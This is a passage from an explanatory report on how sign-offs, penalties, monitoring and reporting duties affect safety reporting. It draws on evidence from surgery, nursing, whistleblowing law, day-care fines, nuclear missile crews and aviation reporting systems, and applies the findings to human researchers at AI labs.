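The Ontario study's results are compatible with a modest benefit from the checklist, but not with anything like the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues found. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

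One explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the checklist without really using it, as the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study. Local teams at the first eight hospitals had taught the checklist through lectures and direct guidance, but Ontario's mandate didn't require such training. Public reporting gave hospitals a reason to record the checklist as completed, and high reported compliance doesn't show whether anyone stopped to listen. This fits the account in which completing the form replaces thinking about safety.

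But there are other explanations. Ontario had less room for improvement, because its death rate was already lower than the rate the first eight hospitals reached with the checklist, although the mix of operations differed. Three months may also be too short for teams to change how they work. And the original result may exaggerate the benefit, because Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals and the staff knew they were being studied.

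Neither study measured how often people raised concerns, so they can't show whether the checklist affected anyone's motivation to do so. They do suggest that making a procedure compulsory doesn't reliably reproduce the results of introducing it carefully. The Ontario results are also evidence against the most pessimistic view of sign-offs, since patients did no worse after hospitals adopted the checklist. If surgical teams became less vigilant because they relied on it, the effect on outcomes was too small to detect or was offset by other benefits.

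### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient, which is closer to a sign-off by several people. Zayed Alsulami and colleagues (2012) reviewed 16 studies of double-checking and found too little evidence to say whether it works, though one of the studies found that it reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand medicines given. Alain Koyama and colleagues (2020) later reviewed 13 studies and also could not conclude that two checkers prevent more errors than one.

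An independent check requires the second nurse to work out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In practice, a busy nurse may show a colleague the syringe and ask her to confirm the dose, which makes it easy to agree. The reviews therefore don't show that independent checking fails, but they do mean hospitals have relied on a second signature for decades without strong evidence that it works. A lab could get more from its signers by asking each to write down the main risks of a test before seeing what the others wrote.

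### Legal duties to report

A sign-off is required at a fixed point in the work, while a duty to report applies whenever someone learns of a problem. In the United States, some laws require people to report wrongdoing and may penalise them for staying silent. Others protect employees who report from retaliation or pay them part of the money the government recovers. Lawmakers have reason to think employees need encouragement, since across five studies reviewed in 1994, an average of 58% of employees who knew of misconduct stayed silent.

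Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel compared these approaches in *The Incentives Matrix* (Texas Law Review, 2010). They asked a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to illegal conduct at work under different legal rules. Four of the survey's eight versions included a single measure: a duty to report, protection from retaliation, a low reward or a high reward. The other four combined the duty with protection, a low reward, a high reward or a fine.

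The results depended on how wrong people thought the conduct was. When they found it morally offensive, a duty to report could be enough, and a reward could be unnecessary or even reduce reporting. Feldman and Lobel suggest that payment turns a moral act into something for sale, which would be a case of crowding out. When people felt no strong moral reason to report, a low reward was the worst option and produced less reporting than either a duty or protection alone. According to Tilton (2018), whose legal analysis *Women and Whistleblowing* draws on the survey, outside incentives mattered much more in these cases.

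Men cared much more than women about the size of the reward, while women cared more about protection and the legal duty to report. Tilton therefore argues that adding a reporting duty to whistleblower laws could encourage more women to report. She also warns that findings about women in general may not apply to professionals in a particular industry, so they may not apply to AI researchers.

Most respondents thought ethics would drive their own decision while money would drive other people's. Feldman and Lobel found that people overestimated their moral motivation and underestimated how much a reward would affect them, although women showed less of this bias. A lab executive who likewise believes that money drives other people might offer staff bonuses for safety reports and weaken the motives they already have.

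In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017, *Motivating Whistleblowers*) found that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report law-breaking that benefited a firm at the public's expense. The rewards did not substantially crowd out the motivation that came from expecting other people's approval or disapproval. Participants made actual choices, whereas Feldman and Lobel's respondents only predicted what they would do, so it is far from settled that rewards crowd out reporting.

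A formal reporting system can also do harm. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which almost nobody used such a system when punishment for misconduct was not both severe and certain, and misconduct was more common than with no system. People may have stopped feeling that good conduct was up to them. When punishment was severe and certain, they were willing to report and misconduct fell substantially. The punishment was for wrongdoing, however, so the result doesn't support punishing people who disclose honest mistakes.

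Feldman and Lobel found that a duty alone can work when people already care, which is encouraging for AI labs. Many safety researchers presumably see a hidden danger as a serious moral matter, so telling them that the company expects them to report it might strengthen their motivation. But the survey was about illegal conduct, and an engineer with a doubt about a test often doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Nobody can enforce the duty if nobody else knows about her doubt, so it would work mainly by making it clear that speaking up is part of her job.

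Seriousness affects whether people report a problem, even without a legal duty. Tilton describes a study in which nurses were more likely to report a colleague to a supervisor for giving the wrong medicine than for not washing their hands between patients. A duty that covers only serious dangers might therefore add little, because staff would often have reported those anyway. They may need more encouragement to report minor problems and near misses, which can warn of a larger failure.

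### Who approves and who can object at AI labs

AI labs' published safety frameworks usually describe approval by the company's top leadership. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

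Other companies are often less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. The frameworks often left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development.

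Few frameworks described anyone independent enough to object. Only Anthropic's described the role of a dedicated risk executive in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure what companies had put in writing by late 2025, so a company could have a strong internal veto that it doesn't publish. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

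Vague wording is a problem for employees as well as outsiders, because a researcher who wants to stop a release needs to know whom to convince and what would count as a sufficient reason. California's SB-53 may add to the vagueness, since it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write promises that are hard to break. They could also encourage staff to focus on whether the company has followed its framework.

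*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more robust arrangement. A named person would own each risk, the board would oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and an audit function, isolated from peer pressure, would be able to challenge those decisions. A named owner makes it harder for each signer to assume that someone else is responsible. A worried employee whose manager had already signed could take her concerns to the auditors.

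It also matters whether approvals leave a record of disagreement. OpenAI's framework provides for documenting the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. That is useful, but an account of the group's reasoning may leave out a member's objection. The labs could let every signer record an objection and require whoever overrules it to explain why in writing. They could also publish how often signers refuse and what happens next. If nobody has refused in several years, the tests may all have been safe, or signing may have become a formality.

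## How punishment affects reporting

An AI lab that requires sign-offs and reports must also decide how to respond when someone breaks its rules. Penalties can deter carelessness and theft, but they can also reduce voluntary safety reports in two ways. People may start to weigh the penalties instead of asking what is right, which is a form of crowding out. Or they may still want to report a problem but fear being punished for it, which is called a chilling effect. Experiments have mostly tested the first effect, while the evidence on the second comes from workplaces and criminal cases.

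### Fines for late parents

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents more than ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept counting until week 20.

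| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse. The fine turned it into a service they could buy, and they kept thinking of it that way after the fine was removed. Alternatively, the small fine may have led parents to believe that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Before the fine, they may have worried that the centre would eventually expel their child, because their contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness.

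Only the explanation about favours involves crowding out, since even perfectly selfish parents could have reacted the same way to learning that the centre was lenient. The fine was fairly small but not trivial. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter would have charged 7.5 to 10 shekels for half an hour.

The same researchers repeated the experiment in ten centres, this time recording each family's behaviour, and got similar results (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*). Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine, which doesn't fit well with the idea that penalties do most damage to the most conscientious people.

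Other researchers have found that fines work as intended. When people in an online survey imagined a similar day-care centre, a fine made them expect to be late less often, and they returned to their original answers once the fine ended. These answers were hypothetical, though, and in Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' work on control, hypothetical answers poorly predicted what people did.

A real fine also succeeded in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging parents for late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96, a drop of roughly 40%. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained that it was introducing the fine because lateness caused trouble for staff. It also charged more for longer delays and higher incomes, and could exclude a child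 as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but a before-and-after comparison in one town can't show which of them mattered.

The information explanation may still apply to AI labs, even though a lab is unlikely to fine researchers a few dollars and researchers wouldn't see losing a career as a fee. If a lab dismisses people for leaks but only sends a reminder to those who skip a safety review, researchers can work out that it takes the rule against leaks more seriously.

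### From an ethical decision to a business decision

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, tested more directly whether penalties change the kind of decision people think they are making. Participants chose whether to keep or break a hypothetical agreement to reduce pollution. In two studies, people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none. The second study also suggested that sanctions made people more likely to see the decision as a business matter than as an ethical one.

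Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, attribute the result to how the possibility of a fine changes people's view of the decision. More people treat it as a business decision and ask whether cheating is profitable. If the fine is small and detection unlikely, they conclude that it is. A strong sanction reduces cheating, but only among people who see a business decision, because those who see an ethical one largely ignore the size of the fine.

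An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that, without a serious penalty, 70% of people who see the decision as a business one cheat, compared with 10% of those who see it as an ethical one. If 40% of people see it as a business decision, 34% cheat overall. A weak fine that raises the business share to 70% increases cheating to 52%. A strong fine might also raise the business share to 70% but reduce cheating in that group to 20%, so that 17% cheat overall.

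A lab can't rely on a strong fine to restore safety reporting in this way, because it can't punish an engineer for keeping quiet about a doubt that nobody knows she had. If penalties elsewhere in the company lead her to ask what a report would do for her career, she faces no penalty for silence that would make her report anyway. This is a risk rather than a finding, because Tenbrunsel and Messick did not test whether the business frame spreads from one decision to another.

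People can see compliance as an ethical choice even when breaking a rule carries a financial penalty. *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (Sooy, 2016) reports an experiment with 480 participants that varied whether managers who broke a rule on pollution or financial disclosure would have to admit fault as well as pay. The prospect of admitting fault made participants more likely to see compliance as an ethical choice when the manager personally faced the penalty, and they complied more often and more fully. When the firm faced it instead, participants already tended to see an ethical choice, and adding fault made no further difference.

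Naming and blaming people who break safety rules could improve compliance but reduce disclosure. Sooy's participants were deciding whether to follow a rule, and could avoid blame by following it. But an engineer who has already made a mistake can avoid blame only by hiding it, so Sooy's result doesn't show how blame affects reporting.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, found that the effect of a fine depends on who receives it. Participants accepted payment to do a task, and anyone who broke the contract left a partner with extra work. Fines payable to the partner did not change average performance, but participants who generally cared about others performed worse and more selfish participants performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, and so could no longer be seen as compensation, people who cared about others became more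 likely to honor the contract.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a penalty can crowd out moral motivation in the people who have the most of it, but can also strengthen it. It suggests that a lab should present a safety penalty as condemnation of the conduct rather than as a way to make up for it. It is unclear how much this would help with reporting, because condemnation also gives people more reason to hide what they did.

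### Sanctions and trust

Penalties may also make people trust their colleagues less. If everybody behaves well under threat, it is hard to tell who would have behaved well anyway. Mulder and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, had groups play games in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. They introduced a sanction in some groups and then removed it. People in those groups then trusted their fellow members less than people in groups that had never had a sanction. When trust had initially been high, the sanction also reduced cooperation.

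A group that has sanctions may find them hard to give up. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about what the group could achieve, and that their support for keeping it stayed strong whatever feedback they received. A research team that has worked under threat of sanctions for years might therefore sincerely want to keep them, partly because its members have never seen what colleagues do without them.

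Another experiment is closer to the problem of silence because it gave people a selfish option that went unpunished. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, found that when this option was available, a sanction could leave the group worse off if people did not expect one another to cooperate. Keeping quiet is such an option in a lab that punishes researchers for unapproved tests but can't punish them for doubts they never voice.

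It is less certain that cooperation falls below its original level when sanctions end. Xiao-Ping Chen, Madan Pillutla and Xin Yao found in two experiments that cooperation dropped significantly after groups lost a system of rewards and punishments. Because the system also used rewards, the drop can't be attributed to punishment alone. A moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the system did, and the improvement was more likely to last.

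Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested punishment by itself in a preregistered experiment with 200 Japanese students. In groups of four, each student received 20 points a round and chose how many to contribute to a fund that the experimenters doubled and split equally. For the first five rounds, some groups lost 12 points per person for contributing fewer than 10. Members of these groups contributed an average of 14.1 points, compared with 8.5 in groups without punishment. Nobody faced punishment in the next five rounds, and the averages fell to 7.7 and 5.7, respectively.

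The previously punished groups still contributed slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mizuno and Shimizu chose their sample size to detect a large effect, so they could have missed a modest one. They also note that their unpunished groups contributed little, which left less cooperation for punishment to undermine. An earlier preregistered experiment by the same researchers also found no harm.

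A good deal of evidence, including a 2011 meta-analysis of nearly 200 effect sizes by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, suggests that punishment usually supports cooperation while it is in force. Punishment can also reinforce a norm by showing that others take it seriously. In research on conservation, when a formal sanction existed, people felt guiltier about failing to do their part and disapproved more of others who failed. In the whistleblowing experiment described above, people were more willing to report misconduct when the punishment for it was both severe and certain.

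These results are evidence against the claim that penalties generally destroy moral motivation. The risk seems greatest when a penalty is weak and looks like a price, or when it makes people who trusted each other think they shouldn't. If a lab clearly explains why it would dismiss someone for stealing model weights, that threat is unlikely to weaken researchers' moral motivation. A bigger concern is that researchers will think an honest report could get them dismissed too.

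### When a report exposes its author

The decision rule introduced earlier needs a change when an engineer caused the hazard herself, because silence is then risky too. Let q be the chance that she is punished if she reports her mistake, and f the chance that the lab finds out and punishes her if she doesn't. She reports when

m + b ≥ c + (q − f)L

As before, let m = 4, b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose q = 0.5 and f = 0.2. If the penalty L is 15, the right side is 5.5 and she reports. If the lab doubles the penalty to 30, the right side rises to 10 and she keeps quiet, even though she cares about safety as much as before and her chance of getting caught hasn't changed. Harsher penalties encourage reporting only when f is greater than q, that is, when people who hide mistakes are punished more often than people who admit them.

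Better monitoring could raise the chance that a lab discovers an unreported mistake, if the mistake shows up in logs. For a mistake that logs barely show, that chance stays near zero, and the lab has little choice but to treat people more leniently when they come forward. The lab could also punish concealment more heavily than the mistake itself, but that only helps if it sometimes discovers concealment.

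In 2010, Tahira Probst and Armando Estrada surveyed 425 employees in five industries with a high risk of injury. For every workplace accident the employees had reported to their employer, they had left about two and a half unreported, so r was about 0.29. Under-reporting was worse where the safety climate was poor, as in the research by Probst and colleagues mentioned earlier, and where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently.

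Probst and Estrada found more underreporting among employees whose supervisors enforced the rules inconsistently, which complicates the case against punishment. If enforcement itself silenced people, employees whose supervisors enforced the rules most reliably should have reported least. Inconsistency may do more harm because employees can't predict how a supervisor will respond to an accident. Still, the survey relied on employees' own accounts of their accidents and workplaces at one point in time, so it can't show that inconsistent enforcement caused the underreporting. Dissatisfied employees may also have remembered more accidents or judged their supervisors more harshly.

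### Criminal prosecutions

Prosecution is the most severe punishment for a mistake, and safety specialists often warn that it stops people reporting. Their standard example comes from the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 near miss at Schiphol airport. Controllers supposedly filed half as many incident reports afterwards. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and others have repeated the figure, but it can't be traced to published counts of reports, so nobody can check which years it compares or whether traffic or reporting rules changed in the meantime. A fall is plausible, but the 50% figure deserves little weight.

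The American nurse RaDonda Vaught is a more recent example. In December 2017, she gave a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee a muscle-paralysing drug instead of the prescribed sedative, and the patient died. Vaught had used an override to take the drug from an electronic cabinet and had missed warnings on the vial. She promptly admitted the mistake. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

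The American Nurses Association warned that treating medical errors as crimes could discourage nurses from reporting them. This fits the rule above, since Vaught's openness did not protect her from prosecution, and other nurses could reasonably raise their estimate of q. The effect is hard to measure. Surveys taken after the verdict can show how worried nurses are, but not how many mistakes they conceal. Comparing reports from before and after March 2022 can't isolate the effect either, because the case was national news and left no comparison group of American nurses who were unlikely to have heard of it. Hospitals were also recovering from the worst of the pandemic, which had changed their workloads and staffing.

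Fear of prosecution is also a poor model for most AI researchers, who are more likely to lose a job than to be prosecuted. The comparison is more useful for showing how news of a single case can change what thousands of people expect, even if employers keep treating nearly all honest reports leniently. A lab that wants its staff to believe in its leniency may need to publicise cases in which someone admitted a mistake and kept their job.

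### Cheating among nuclear missile officers

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a test of nuclear missile operations. Some had received the answers by text message. The officers had been carefully selected and took such tests every month. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to compare officers, so many felt they needed 100%.

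Investigators initially looked at 92 crew members for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it, according to a U.S. Air Force briefing transcript. They eventually concluded that 79 had done one or the other, Jacobson (2014) reports in *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL*. The failure to report is as relevant here as the cheating, because officers who knew that colleagues were faking their scores had a serious safety concern to report.

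The official inquiry was told to examine the base's "training and testing culture" as well as its leadership, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). Investigators found that leaders had "delivered conflicting messages" about integrity and test scores, the Observer-Reporter reports. Commanders pressed young officers for high scores and tacitly condoned some rule-bending, but no commander took part in the cheating or knew exactly how the officers did it. Two parallel reviews reached largely the same conclusions.

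Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James had heard similar complaints when she visited missile crews. According to Garamone's *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*, officers repeatedly told her that the need for perfection had created "a climate of undue stress and fear" and that the system could be very punitive. The inquiry also found that training and evaluation were no longer separate, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Tests that might have shown what officers still had to learn also affected their careers, so officers had a reason to hide gaps in their knowledge.

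Although testing was frequent, the scores therefore gave commanders little reliable information about how well crews knew their work. In a message that PBS quotes, the Air Force's chief of staff, Mark Welsh, said a positive 2013 assessment of the missile force's performance had raised no concern about a "larger, hidden problem". According to Newstalk KGVO, the inquiry concluded that the cheating might never have been discovered without a separate investigation into drug use.

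Afterwards the Air Force stopped demanding perfection all the time and emphasized training more. It also removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The officers faced penalties ranging from letters of counsel to courts-martial.

The Malmstrom case is good evidence that selecting people carefully and testing them often doesn't prevent widespread concealment. It is weaker evidence that demands for perfection caused the concealment. The people investigators interviewed had an interest in blaming the system. A perfect score could help an officer's career, so ambition may have mattered as much as fear. Loyalty to friends could also explain why so many kept quiet. Separating these causes would require comparing Malmstrom with missile bases that put different amounts of pressure on their crews.

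Malmstrom is an imperfect parallel for AI research, because researchers don't sit monthly exams and doubting a test's safety is different from not knowing an answer. A lab that rewarded teams for clean safety records would be a closer match. Those teams would have a reason to make their records look clean, and managers who never asked how the teams achieved them would be repeating the mistake of Malmstrom's commanders.

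### Just culture

Many safety specialists try to limit these problems through just culture, a rule that people are punished for recklessness and sabotage but not for honest mistakes. The idea owes much to the psychologist James Reason. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, developed widely used categories for sorting behaviour, which the examples below apply to an AI lab.

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
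|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip or lapse | An engineer selects the wrong setting and gives a model internet access | Support her and redesign the settings page |
| At-risk behaviour: a chosen shortcut whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly thinks is justified | She skips a containment check because it usually finds nothing | Coach her and find out why people skip the check |
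| Reckless behaviour: consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She knows that containment has failed and runs the test anyway | Discipline her |

Investigators classify a case by what the person intended and knew, not by how much damage followed. James Reason also suggested a substitution test, which asks whether someone else with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If several colleagues admit that they skip the same check, punishing the engineer who reported it leaves the hazard in place and teaches the others to say nothing.

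One objection is that people will become careless if they can escape punishment by calling negligence a mistake. Nagin and colleagues' call-centre experiment provides some support for this worry, since a significant fraction of staff cheated more when they thought the company was catching less cheating. Someone harmed by an error may also feel that coaching the person responsible is not enough, particularly if that person had ignored a warning.

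Defenders of just culture usually reply that it keeps the penalties that can deter people. Nobody chooses to have a lapse of attention, so threatening to punish lapses mostly affects whether people admit them. An employer can still retrain people, change their duties or remove them from work they can't do safely. Hidden mistakes are neither punished nor corrected, so a harsh policy may produce less accountability than intended.

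This reply is convincing for slips but less so for shortcuts. People take shortcuts deliberately, so a credible penalty might well prevent some. A lab could reasonably coach a researcher the first time she takes a shortcut and discipline her if she ignores the coaching, as long as she knew about the policy in advance. If one shortcut could release a dangerous model, the lab might have to be stricter, although it would also have more to lose if people hid their shortcuts.

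People can also disagree about which category a case belongs in. Vaught's supporters saw an honest error in a hospital where nurses often had to override the cabinet, while prosecutors saw a nurse who had ignored one warning after another. Both judged her after a patient had died, when the danger looked more obvious than it may have at the time. An engineer who can't predict how her employer would classify her mistake has to allow for the harshest classification, so uncertainty alone can keep q high. Aviation reduces that uncertainty by waiving some penalties for people who report promptly. A lab could publish anonymised decisions, and it could have safety specialists make them rather than the investigators who look for leaks.

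Marx's categories are least helpful when someone deliberately breaks an information rule because she thinks safety requires it. A researcher who shows an outside evaluator a confidential test result hasn't made an honest mistake, and she may have thought carefully about the risk. The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 concerned sensitive information, so a promise to forgive honest mistakes might not reassure staff who read about them. A lab would also have to say which disclosures it permits, to whom, and what a researcher should do if her managers refuse to listen.

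## How aviation, nuclear power and hospitals combine monitoring with reporting

Airline pilots file thousands of safety reports a month, even though recorders capture nearly everything a crew does with an aircraft. This is evidence against the strongest form of the crowding-out hypothesis, that people under heavy monitoring will stop volunteering safety information. Nuclear plants and hospitals also monitor their staff while asking them to speak up, but their results are more mixed.

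### Flight recorders

Besides the crash-protected recorder used in accident investigations, many airliners carry a second device whose data the airline routinely downloads. Some of these devices track more than 2,000 measurements, according to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration that is still active. Software then searches the flights for anything outside limits the airline has chosen, such as descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach or banking by more than 45 degrees. A pilot who does either can expect the airline to find out, whether or not she reports it.

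European rules require airlines to monitor flight data on aeroplanes above 27,000 kilograms, and the monitoring must be non-punitive, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In the United States the programmes are voluntary. Fifty-seven operators had one in 2026 and four more were waiting for approval, the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* reports. The FAA asked for public comments that year and received only one, from the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union. The union supported the programme, even though it records the union's own members at work.

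Airlines that record flight data still need reports from crews. IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), which an international federation of pilots' associations wrote for its members to use with airlines, notes that flight data may be incomplete and may not explain why something happened. For example, a recorder can show a steep descent, but not that the crew misunderstood an instruction or were exhausted.

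Under British guidance, crews must still report events even though the flight recorder may detect them. If the recorder detects a serious incident that the crew did not report, the crew should file a report afterwards, according to the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*. IFALPA's template treats this late report as if the pilot had filed it at the time, so a pilot who hesitated has no reason to delay further.

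Airlines could also use the recorder to estimate the reporting share r, by checking what fraction of the events it detected had already appeared in crew reports. They would learn little from this estimate about how often crews report hazards that the recorder can't detect, which are the ones an airline most needs its crews to report.

### Keeping flight data separate from discipline

Pilots accept this much monitoring partly because their managers usually can't see whose flight the data came from. In American programmes, the software hides anything that could identify the crew when it first processes the data. A gatekeeper, typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can recover the crew's names for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally makes the contact.

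Under IFALPA's template agreement, the airline keeps no record of the event in the pilot's file, and a pilot can decline an interview without punishment. The airline may ask for extra training, but not as a test or a disciplinary measure. The monitoring group must agree unanimously before a crew is identified. The group includes a union representative, who can't also be a manager who oversees pilots. If either side misuses the data, the other can revoke the agreement. Because the template comes from the pilots' side, it is better evidence of what pilots want than of what every airline has signed.

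The protection has exceptions, which are roughly the same as those in just culture. The FAA's enforcement rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars the agency from using data from an approved programme against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In Britain, the agreement between an airline and its crews must specify when the airline can lift confidentiality because of gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern.

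If an airline does too little about dangerous trends in the data, the FAA can also withdraw its approval and the protection from enforcement that comes with it. This gives pilots some assurance that the monitoring is used to improve safety.

An AI lab would have trouble applying this model to insider-risk monitoring, because that monitoring exists to catch deliberate acts, which the aviation rules exclude. The model suits records of experiments better. If a log showed that an engineer had set up a test environment badly, a gatekeeper chosen by the researchers could ask her what happened without telling her manager. Evidence that someone had copied model weights would go straight to the security team. Some logs would be consistent with either a mistake or a deliberate act, so the lab and its researchers would need to agree in advance who looks at those first.

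### NASA's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

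AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA wanted a national reporting system but realised that people would not trust one run by the agency that punishes them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA began doing so in April 1976. NASA's analysts remove everything that could identify the person who reported, return the part of the form with the person's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

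Filing also brings limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all the conditions listed in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

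The number of reports has grown enormously since the early years.

| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| First years of the system | about 400 |
| 2014 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| 2025 | about 11,000 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |
| June 2026 | 11,992 |

*ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (AIN, 2025) gives the 2025 average, and *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (NASA CALLBACK, 2026) gives the June 2026 count. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 5,792 of the June reports, flight attendants 2,022, and air traffic controllers 432.

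These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring destroys reporting, but they don't measure how willing people are to report. The drop in 2020 coincided with the collapse of air travel during the pandemic. Online forms have made filing easier, and NASA also receives reports that airline staff first sent to their employer's programme.

Other programmes have recently received fewer reports. One covering the US Air Force's transport and tanker fleet was on track to receive 543 reports in fiscal 2025, down from 688 the year before, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). Reports to a programme for business aviation also fell in 2025. The foundation that runs it suggested that seasonal effects, safer flying or lower participation might explain the fall, but couldn't tell which.

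Immunity also makes it harder to tell why people report. Radar can show controllers that a pilot has strayed into restricted airspace, so her chance of punishment if she doesn't report, f, might be 0.2. Immunity could cut her chance of punishment if she does report, q, to 0.05. Suppose the penalty L is 30, the effort c is 1, and the pilot cares nothing about safety and expects her report to do no good. In the decision rule for someone who caused a hazard herself, the left side is then 0 and the right side is 1 − 0.15 × 30 = −3.5, so she reports anyway.

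Two reports that NASA published in August 2026, without verifying them, illustrate different motives for reporting. A private pilot described flying half a mile into controlled airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute. He may well have wanted to help others avoid the mistake, but he also had reason to protect himself from the consequences of a violation. An air traffic controller described a jet approaching Teterboro, New Jersey, on a collision course with a small aircraft that was not on the controller's frequency. The controller was "absolutely begging" for somebody to review the approach procedure, and had no obvious violation to excuse. The controller's report is much closer to what an AI lab needs from its researchers.

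### Denmark's reform

Denmark's aviation incident reports were not reliably confidential at first. In 1997, the freedom-of-information law forced the regulator to reveal their contents. Airlines complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). This is better evidence of a chilling effect on reporting than the similar figure for Dutch controllers, because it comes from the agency that received the reports. But Christensen gives only the ratio, and other things may have changed between 1996 and 1998.

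In 2000, the head of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers didn't report incidents. Parliament took up the matter and changed the law in 2001. Controllers, pilots and certified mechanics who report an incident within 72 hours are now immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), no other Danish law guarantees immunity for an act that would otherwise be punishable.

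| Type of report | Year before | First year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic control | 15 | 980 |
| Losses of separation (aircraft too close together) | 15 | 40–50 |

The second row is a fairer comparison than the more famous first row. All 15 of the earlier reports seem to have concerned losses of separation, while the new system also covered lesser problems such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. On a like-for-like basis, reporting roughly tripled. Both sets of figures come from GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation-safety specialists. Pilots' reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

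Several changes besides immunity could have increased reporting. Reporting became compulsory, with fines for people who failed to report, and the regulator told each profession exactly which events to report. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, wrote to every controller and held many briefings. It set up an investigation department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report electronically, and told them what came of their reports. Twice a year it brought controllers together to discuss recent incidents, replaying the radar recordings where possible.

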